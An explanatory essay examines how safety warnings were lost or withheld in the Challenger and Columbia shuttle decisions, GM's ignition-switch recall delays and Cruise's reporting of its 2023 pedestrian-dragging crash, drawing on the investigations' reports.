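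When the call resumed at about 11 pm, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Thiokol was still concerned about temperature but considered the data inconclusive. He said the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and the second would seal if the first did not. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized this kind of reasoning, comparing it to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam and claiming a safety factor of three. The managers had restated a sign of failure as a margin of safety, since the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

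Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly felt he had already had his say. While the line was muted, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued to the NASA managers beside him for a delay. But just before the break, McDonald had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the second ring, and Hardy took this as support for launching.

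### What the launch officials heard

At about 11:30 pm Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings. NASA's launch rules covered weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy believed the seals were an issue for his own level of management and had been resolved.

At about 5 am Marshall's director, William Lucas, asked Reinartz and Mulloy what had happened and learned that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold, that some of them had at first recommended against launching below 53°F, and that everyone now agreed to launch. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The warning therefore failed in at least two ways, because Marshall's managers overruled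 it and nobody passed it on to Aldrich.

A second contractor's warning did reach Aldrich that morning, but he did not recognise it as an objection. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. His vice president Robert Glaysher told the launch meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich recalled hearing that the ice posed a small additional risk that nobody could quantify, and that Glaysher had not asked him to stop the launch. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said Glaysher's statement didn't sound like Rockwell's usual "no-go". The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission faulted Rockwell for being ambiguous and NASA for not taking the unknown risk seriously enough.

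### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Past flights supported the higher figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs gave a rate of perhaps 1 in 50, and Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it slightly below 1 in 100.

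NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. In a safety analysis for a mission with a plutonium power supply, they wrote that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried a crew. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The analysis relied on engineering judgment instead of failure counts, which made it hard to explain why the engineers themselves judged the risk so differently.

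Feynman (1987) also described asking three engineers and Lovingood to write down the chance that a main engine failure would end a shuttle flight. The engineers all put it at around 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that it could not be quantified, but when Feynman pressed him, he settled on 1 in 100,000.

Four slips of paper are weak evidence about a whole agency, and engineers and managers were not as neatly divided as people often suggest. Feynman's appendix to the commission's report gives the Marshall engineers' figure as 1 in 300, but engineers at the engine's manufacturer had estimated 1 in 10,000. Lovingood was also the manager who had wanted to warn Aldrich the night before the launch, so his faith in the engines did not stop him from taking a specific warning seriously. But the Marshall engineers' figure was much closer to the loss rate for the shuttle as a whole, which was two in 135 flights,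 or about 1 in 68.

Feynman suspected that NASA's leaders had exaggerated the shuttle's abilities because they wanted money from Congress, and then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better. He thought this let them make their claims sincerely. He admitted that many people had told him his theory was wrong.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In his book *Visual Explanations*, the statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts, arguing that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show it. None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights, and they left out the flights without damage. Tufte drew that graph himself. It showed damage rising as temperature fell, and he claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

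Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn this graph. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, because nobody had supplied the others. Tufte's graph also mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures, which differed by 11°F on the January 1985 flight. And it scores damage of all kinds, mostly erosion, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. They argued against flying so far outside the conditions they had experience of, and did not claim to have proved that cold caused the leaks.

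The reply is persuasive about what the engineers knew. Their charts also persuaded Thiokol's own managers at first, who accepted the recommendation until Marshall objected. Tufte still has a point about the presentation, which Robison and colleagues concede could have been better. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. The best answer was the difference in soot between that flight and the colder one, and Boisjoly showed his managers the photographs while NASA was off the line. A simple comparison of the two flights might have helped, but it could not have met a demand for proof that the joint would fail.

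### How small anomalies became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept damage that the design did not allow for, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time they found an anomaly, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, which made the next anomaly look less alarming. In her account, the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken NASA's rules.

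On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one O-ring by 0.053 inches, and this became part of the "experience base" engineers used to judge later damage. After worse damage in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

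The other part of Vaughan's explanation is structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure hides information without anyone intending it. NASA required its projects to log every in-flight anomaly and report it to Aldrich's office. But the booster project no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it didn't log the erosion. Marshall's order for new rocket casings to test a better joint might also have alerted Aldrich, but the budget for them went directly from Marshall to headquarters.

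The Rogers Commission was more critical of Marshall's managers, who it thought tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. Vaughan's account seems better at explaining the years before the accident, when people followed procedures that filtered out the warning, but it does less to excuse the final evening. Lovingood saw that Aldrich ought to know and told his boss so, which suggests that a manager inside the same culture could still recognise the danger.

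### The Columbia slide

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat shield on the left wing, according to the investigators' summary on Spaceflight Now. The hole destroyed the shuttle during re-entry, after more than two weeks in orbit.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue. The Board noted that Aldrich had told the Rogers Commission about a contractor's concerns over foam as an example of how well the programme managed risk. NASA's database recorded only the foam strikes that someone had declared anomalies, which hid the trend, much as had happened with the O-rings.

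During Columbia's flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team briefed managers with slides from Boeing. One slide dealt with whether foam could break through the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its title said that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the computer model tended to overestimate damage, which a hurried reader would have taken as good news.

The bad news was further down the slide, under several levels of bullet points in progressively smaller type. The slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, to mean quite different things. In one line the word described how far the model had overestimated damage in tests, in another how much harm foam could do once it got through a tile's coating, and near the bottom how far the real strike lay outside the test data. Only the last line gave the sizes, and readers had to divide them to find that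 the foam was more than 600 times larger than the piece in the tests. Managers could therefore infer almost nothing about this strike from the model's overestimates in tests.

The slide contained no false statement and included the crucial figures, but its title was the conclusion that the data supported least. "This foam was 600 times larger than anything we tested" would have fitted in the same space. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, pointed to the investigators' page on the slide and commented that serious analysis needs serious tools.

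Managers had decided that the strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began, so a better slide might not have been enough. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had again inverted the burden of proof. It also observed that information is simplified, or "rolled-up", as it rises through a hierarchy, until weak signals are lost.

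### Who should be able to say no

The Columbia investigators called for an independent technical authority because they doubted that better procedures or communication would be enough. NASA's programme manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule, and could grant waivers from technical requirements. The investigators wanted engineers who did not answer to that manager to control both the requirements and the waivers. By 2003 the shuttle had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

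The board's models included the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Its contractors put technical recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed written reports and could not substitute briefing slides for them. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, managers had to examine the decision more critically themselves. Under that rule, the silence after Reinartz's question would have been a reason for managers to question the decision further.

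NASA had already tried something similar in 1986, when it created a safety office after the Rogers Commission recommended one with direct authority and independence from the programmes it oversaw. But the office never got direct authority, and safety staff around the agency still relied on other programmes and centres for money. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 1990 that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation, and another review team reached a similar conclusion in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed giving safety officials one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that they could stop a launch on their own.

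After Columbia, NASA set up a technical authority outside the programme managers' chain of command. The board's history of the earlier office suggests that who funds such a body matters as well as whom it reports to. In 1990 the auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check.

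## How General Motors engineers and lawyers missed a fatal ignition switch

Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew by 2005 that an ignition switch was faulty, but most of them did not think it was dangerous, whereas everyone on the calls before the Challenger launch knew that a failed joint could kill the crew. GM began recalling cars with the switch in February 2014. It had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, and Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) puts the number of deaths at 124.

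Much of the evidence comes from two investigations. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 people. Federal prosecutors investigated separately and settled with GM in 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM admitted were true.

### A switch that turned off the airbags

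A small spring-loaded plunger held the ignition switch in the "run" position while the car was moving. GM specified that turning the switch out of "run" should take a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres, about what a 150-gram weight exerts when hung from the end of a 10-centimetre lever. The switch GM installed turned more easily, so a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it.

When the switch slipped to "accessory" or "off", the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, which is sensible in a parked car, but these cars could be travelling at full speed. Some GM employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the switch out of "run", but the engineers who later investigated the stalls did not. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas calling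 this a failure to understand "how the car was built".

In early 2002, the supplier told Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, that the part did not meet the specification. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion that year and later in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars.

### How "customer convenience" decided what happened next

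Customers complained almost immediately, and cars stalled on GM's own test drivers and visiting journalists. GM's engineers classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), they did so because they wrongly believed that drivers could still steer after the power steering failed. The safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), agreed with GM that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect.

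GM would have had to fix the switch if it had labelled the problem a safety defect. Labelling it an inconvenience lowered its priority and meant that any fix had to justify its cost. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later because none of the proposed fixes was "an acceptable business case". One rejected proposal, a change to the head of the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car.

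The label also determined who heard about the problem. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice about it that GM sent to dealers, but not to owners, in February 2005. The notice used the word "stall", but the service bulletin that replaced it in December left the word out. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the car. According to the facts GM admitted, a senior manager in the group that investigated safety problems ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would naturally say "stalling". A dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the plastic key insert that the bulletin recommended.

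Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that GM's engineers focused on cost because they did not understand that the fault was a safety defect. This is only part of the explanation. During the first inquiry, the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance, who did not know about the airbags either, argued that losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it regardless of cost. In 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault that disabled only the power steering, and acknowledged that this was a safety defect. So the engineers could have recognized the stalls as a safety defect from what they already knew.

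Misclassification also made the pattern harder for outsiders to see. By the end of 2013, GM had sent NHTSA 2,004 reports of death and injury claims involving the recalled models, according to *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. NHTSA's system had no code for ignition switches. GM filed one fatal crash that followed a stall under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another under "Unknown". Not all of the claims involved the switch, but nobody could have counted the ones that did by searching the codes. NHTSA reviewed data on the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided each time that it did not have enough to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

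### Settling claims one at a time

GM's lawyers had better evidence than its engineers did. The Cobalt's airbag module recorded the position of the ignition switch in a crash. From 2007, an airbag engineer who worked mainly with the lawyers kept track of crashes in which the airbags had failed. In many of these crashes, the switch was in the "accessory" or "off" position.

People outside GM had already worked out why the airbags failed. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer reported that the switch position had stopped the airbags from deploying in a crash that killed two teenagers. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April and cited GM's own service bulletin. A GM lawyer forwarded their study to the company's safety investigators in July 2012.

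A lawyer settling a claim has to estimate what a jury might award for that crash, and can do so without asking whether other drivers are in danger. In early 2011 an engineer told GM's legal staff that, in a Tennessee crash that killed a nursing student, an "anomaly" had left her airbags without power. GM's outside lawyers had already warned the company that it might have to pay punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant, for neglecting the problem for so long. GM settled the case three months later, which ended the risk of punitive damages in that lawsuit but left the switch in all the other cars.

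ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, notes that some of GM's lawyers believed it was their job to spot trends in litigation that pointed to a safety problem. In July 2011 they took the unusual step of arranging a meeting with the safety investigators and showed them photographs of three serious crashes. But the manager who ran the investigators' group day to day was the man who had kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin. Before the meeting, he had written to a colleague that the problem was "ugly". He assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by March 2012.

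That month, engineers looking for an electrical fault at a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. One of them got scales for weighing fish from a bait and tackle shop to measure the force needed to turn it. Another searched GM's records and found the complaints and the 2005 bulletin. The next day he reported that the switch was probably why the airbags had failed, and in May the engineers confirmed with better equipment that most of the older switches turned too easily.

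In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt. They answered that the engineers were still working on a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. The engineers didn't understand why switches in cars built after the middle of 2006 worked properly. DeGiorgio had authorised a stronger switch in April 2006 without changing the part number, so the old and new switches looked identical from the outside. When the investigator asked him in 2012 whether he had changed the switch, he denied making any changes that mattered.

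An expert for the family of a woman killed in Georgia compared an old switch with a newer one and found what General Motors had missed. In April 2013 the family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio X-rays in which the newer switch's plunger was visibly longer. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of a change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He has said that he told two superiors, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

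GM's lawyers then hired their own expert for the Georgia case, and the safety investigator paused his work to wait for the expert's findings. In June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit some trees and the driver's airbag did not deploy. GM's expert confirmed the difference between the switches in July. Outside counsel urged GM to settle, warning that the family's lawyer could argue that GM "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". GM settled the case for $5 million.

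The company's leaders say they learned of the problem very late. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, heard of it in December 2013, according to MPR News. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, told a U.S. Senate hearing that he learned of it in early February 2014, after executives had voted for a recall. His department had been settling the claims for years. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) cites an anonymous source who said that directors never received the internal reports on the switch.

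### The list of words to avoid

On 31 January 2008 GM held a training session for engineers who designed soft interior trim, such as headliners. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement in which GM admitted reporting the defect too late, reproduces the slides. One lists 69 words and phrases to avoid in reports and presentations. They include "Challenger" and lurid terms such as "rolling sarcophagus", "Kevorkianesque" and "you're toast", but also ordinary words that an engineer needs to report a danger, such as "dangerous", "failure", "serious" and "life-threatening".

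Another slide offered substitutes:

| Instead of | Write | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter | Loses the sense that someone must fix it |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications | Can't tell an established danger from a possible one |
| Defect | Does not perform to design | Loses the word that the recall law uses, and can't learn that the design itself is dangerous |
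| Bad | Below specification | Can't tell whether it matters |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm | Gains a measurement |

The last substitution is good advice. So is the suggestion on one slide to write "would run for 3-4 seconds and then quit" instead of complaining about engineering screw-ups. But the guidance removed judgements without requiring them anywhere else. It listed "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" as an example of an unhelpful comment, even though a driver who writes this has reported a near miss. An engineer using the approved language could accurately describe the Cobalt's switch as a condition in which torque was below specification, but a vice president with 40 reports would have no reason to read that one first.

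The reason given in the slides was that words might be "taken out of context" later, and that lawyers suing another carmaker had used an internal memo at trial. In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey valued each death in a fuel-tank fire at $200,000 and put the cost to GM at $2.40 a car. Lawyers for burned passengers also used that memo against GM, as Jennings and Trautman (2016) describe in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*. One Los Angeles jury in 1999 awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge reduced.

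GM's fear of litigation was therefore realistic, but the evidence that guarded wording protects a company is weak. GM had defended itself by saying that Ivey's thinking was his own. It lost that defence in 1998, when a note came to light in which one of its own lawyers said Ivey's documents could be among the most damaging if GM ever had to produce them. In the Georgia case, outside counsel worried about GM's torque specification, its old engineering inquiries and how long it had known about the defect, none of which depended on how its documents were worded. The plaintiffs had also found the bulletin even though it omitted the word "stall". Prosecutors later cited that omission, and NHTSA published GM's list of words to avoid. Attorney-client privilege protects some legal advice, but a company can't count on it to cover ordinary engineering reports.

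This is only one case, and careful wording may have helped GM in lawsuits that never became famous. The list did not cause the original mistake, because engineers had classified the stalls as an inconvenience more than two years earlier, but it is evidence of a habit that GM went on to teach. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* highlights Valukas's finding that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any.

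### Committees, champions and the "GM nod"

GM took about 20 months to announce a recall after its engineers had traced the airbag failures to the switch. The managers responsible did not put the switch into GM's formal recall process until November 2013. That process should have been quick: investigators took a suspected defect to a weekly review meeting, another committee made a recommendation, and three vice presidents decided. Until then, the managers discussed the switch "offline", at meetings chaired by a series of "executive champions". The first champion heard the switch explanation in May 2012 and encouraged more scientific study.

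NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable". Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then nobody carried it out, and the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed at somebody else. They also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because whoever proposed a change that affected several models became responsible for the cost in all of them.

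A committee could also delay GM's legal duty to report a defect. A carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, and at GM only the three vice presidents could make that determination. Engineers and lawyers could know about the defect for months before the company officially decided that it existed. Managers wanted the parts, an affordable fix and a complete explanation ready before that decision. The official in charge of the recall process wrote in December 2013 that the last thing GM needed was "to rush a decision".

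The vice presidents voted on 31 January 2014, 87 days after the switch entered the formal process. In November 2013, GM had told NHTSA that this step took 13 days on average. NHTSA had complained that summer that GM tended "to focus on proving the issue [wa]s not a safety defect". NASA's managers had made a similar mistake, though they had only one evening to decide.

### What GM changed, and who judged it

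GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases. It appointed a vice president for safety, and its directors set up a risk committee. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum at the time, and required it to disavow, in its training, the kind of advice given on the 2008 slides. The most useful term in NHTSA's order may be the one that bars GM from postponing a recall meeting because it has not yet found the exact cause or a remedy. GM had delayed for that reason through most of 2012 and 2013.

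In the 2015 settlement, GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an outside monitor for three years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company*, the monitor's job included checking whether evidence from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls, which directly addressed the legal department's failure. But the monitor's reports went to prosecutors and GM under confidentiality rules, so the public could not learn from them whether the change worked.

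Other evidence of improvement is thin. GM recalled millions more vehicles for other faults in 2014, including the Chevrolet Impala. The Truth About Cars' *Barra Returns To Face Congress Post-Valukas Report* (2014) reports that an employee had warned about the Impala's ignition switch in 2005. This shows that GM acted on old warnings under intense public pressure, but not how it treats new ones without that pressure. GM completed NHTSA's three-year order in 2017, which mainly shows that it complied with the order. Buckley's *Jim Bovenzi, General Motors* reports that Mark Reuss, a senior executive, said the affair had changed GM's culture more than its bankruptcy did, but Reuss was hardly neutral.

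Critics also doubted Valukas's independence. He chaired Jenner & Block, which already worked for GM, and in 2015 he represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors. He cleared Barra and Millikin and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety called his report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" and complained that he never established who had chosen the weaker switch in 2001, when a safer design was available.

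Much of Valukas's factual account has held up. Prosecutors praised the internal investigation, and the facts GM admitted to them cover many of the same events. The two accounts differ most over intent. Valukas described people who lacked urgency and understanding, while prosecutors charged that from the spring of 2012 GM schemed to conceal the defect from its regulator. That charge covers the period after GM's engineers had found the cause, when ignorance could no longer explain the delay. As GM's own lawyer, Valukas had the most reason to be generous about what its managers intended.

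## What Cruise knew about its 2023 crash and what it told regulators

Evidence about General Motors' faulty ignition switch took years to reach the company's executives. Executives at Cruise, the robotaxi company GM bought in 2016, learned the worst fact about the 2023 crash in about nine hours, but Cruise failed to tell most of the officials who had to judge whether its cars were safe.

The most detailed account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators.

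### Why the car moved again

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), stopping with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

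Cruise's software responded to a collision according to where on the car it happened. The 2023 crash called for an emergency stop, but the software misclassified it as a side collision, which called for the car to pull over out of traffic. The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The laser sensors had detected little of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

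The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The woman's body was obstructing one of the wheels, and the car stopped when its software detected that the wheels were turning at different speeds. A side camera had her legs in view throughout. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

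### Nine hours from the street to the executives

Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving. One recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Someone told him to bring his phone to Cruise instead of posting them in the usual Slack channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy.

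Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that this finding is easy to misread because the remote operators were contractors rather than employees. People working for Cruise therefore seem to have known almost at once. Cruise did not interview the operators until more than a week later. Its incident team first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to raise the severity rating.

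Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, used the remote operators' data to work out what had happened. At 3:45 am he wrote to the 77 employees in the crisis team's Slack channel that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. His post did not mention the woman, but when a colleague asked whether she was under the car as it moved, he replied, "I believe so".

More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6 am, where Wood's finding came up. During it, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and five other leaders that the car had moved one or two lengths. His message was accurate, but it too left out the woman, who was the reason the movement mattered. Vogt replied by suggesting they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. Cruise staff later called the movement the "secondary movement" or the "pullover".

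Senior leaders discussed the dragging at another meeting at 6:45 am. More than 100 employees had received the information before Cruise briefed its first government official, though probably not all of them understood it. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, is on the attendance list for the 6 am meeting, but said she did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office later that morning.

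### The statement nobody corrected

At 12:16 am, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that it had moved again. The company's first public statement, at 12:53 am, also left out the dragging. Early news reports had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and executives who felt "under siege" were determined to correct those reports.

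By 6:45 am Cruise's leaders knew that their account was incomplete. They considered changing it, but according to one interviewee they decided they would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. On 5 October Forbes asked Cruise about the dragging. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes reported the dragging the next day, citing a local politician. Cruise dropped the line only on 13 October, after one of its lawyers wrote, "I don't think we can say this".

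A statement written three hours after a crash is often wrong, so a company needs to decide in advance who will correct it. Koopman recommends telling people immediately that a correction is coming, then giving them everything the company knows. A correction would have brought Cruise another day of bad headlines, but it got those anyway when Forbes published the story.

### Why the video did not speak for itself

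Cruise had a 45-second video of the whole crash by the time it briefed officials on 3 October. It planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. David Estrada, the head of government affairs, had first wanted to open with a clip showing only the Nissan's collision, but colleagues preparing to brief NHTSA, the federal regulator, chose the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

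| Audience on 3 October | What they saw | Who raised the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser, morning | Full video, over a poor connection | Nobody |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | A video that kept freezing | Nobody |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 am | Disputed: the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Nobody |
| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 pm | Nothing, because this was a phone call | Nobody |
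| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 pm | Full video, as many as six times | The officials |
| Reporters, through the afternoon | A 21-second video that ended at the impact | Nobody |

Cruise was ready to discuss the dragging with NHTSA. At a preparatory meeting Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an explanation prepared. NHTSA had already asked by email how the car was controlled "following impact", so Cruise did not need to wait for a question. But during the meeting with NHTSA, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and at least two participants recalled that he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Either Wood or an official remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath, but nobody from Cruise said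 that the car had done this.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, and officials discovered the dragging by watching it. The dragging would have been easy to miss because the video had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, only one of which captured it. A viewer had to be looking at that view, keep watching after a horrifying collision, and realise that the woman was still under the car. Cruise participants in the DMV meeting recalled officials with their heads in their hands. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, said that he was watching the officials' reactions rather than the screen and left the meeting unaware of the dragging.

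Wood and Raman recalled that Wood told the DMV the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe, stable stop. Even an official who knew the term would not have learned from it that the car had dragged anyone.

The city officials noticed the car's movement because they had a clear picture and knew what to look for. One asked whether the car was moving "with the woman underneath it". Koopman (2024) observes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the city's emergency responders regularly analyse crashes. The clear picture alone may have been enough, since two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time also noticed the movement. But Raman had noticed the car move again that morning without realising that it was dragging someone.

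Even over the bad connection, Cruise could have told regulators, "The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet." Saying this required no engineering skill, only enough interactional expertise to know which seconds of the video mattered. Cruise showed the video without stating a conclusion, whereas the title of the Columbia slide pointed readers to the wrong one. An AI developer would make the same mistake as Cruise if it sent a regulator thousands of test transcripts without saying which ones are alarming.

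Only one audience had asked about the dragging, so Cruise could have discovered the problem that day by comparing what happened at each briefing. But its leaders never brought the teams together to do this, and they closed the crisis channel that evening.

### Three written reports

NHTSA required a written report within a day of the crash, with updates after 10 and 30 days, and asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody added the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed a lack of oversight by lawyers. But Koopman points to Slack messages in which the draft was approved by the communications director and by Fenrick, who had called the car's movement after the impact the biggest issue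 that same morning.

For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates to the incident and "any status on the ped". One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of the woman's medical condition. The paralegal thought he was answering both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Even a careful reply might not have mentioned the dragging, because Cruise had known about it since the first day and it was not new information. A form limited to new information will miss anything the first report left out, whether it is used for car crashes or under the incident-reporting duties AI developers now have.

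Cruise finally told NHTSA about the dragging in its 30-day report, which described the car as "pulling the individual forward". GM had urged Cruise to disclose the dragging and Bleich had insisted on it. One of Cruise's lawyers had thought this unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover it.

### Poor leadership or intent to deceive

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators. It said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that hiding the dragging from the DMV alone would have made little sense, because Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and played it for city officials it regarded as adversaries.

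There is better evidence that people at Cruise noticed the misunderstanding and let it stand. Interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not asked about the dragging, and said something like "we dodged a bullet". Just after that meeting, Fenrick wrote to Raman that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car moved after running over the woman. She called this a "bigger concern", so she may have been worried rather than relieved, but nobody at Cruise then contacted the regulators to explain.

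Federal prosecutors went further than the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This does not directly contradict the firm's findings, because the charge concerned the written report, while the firm's defence of Cruise rested mainly on the video. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. Still, the admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that the omission was only an unsupervised paralegal's mistake.

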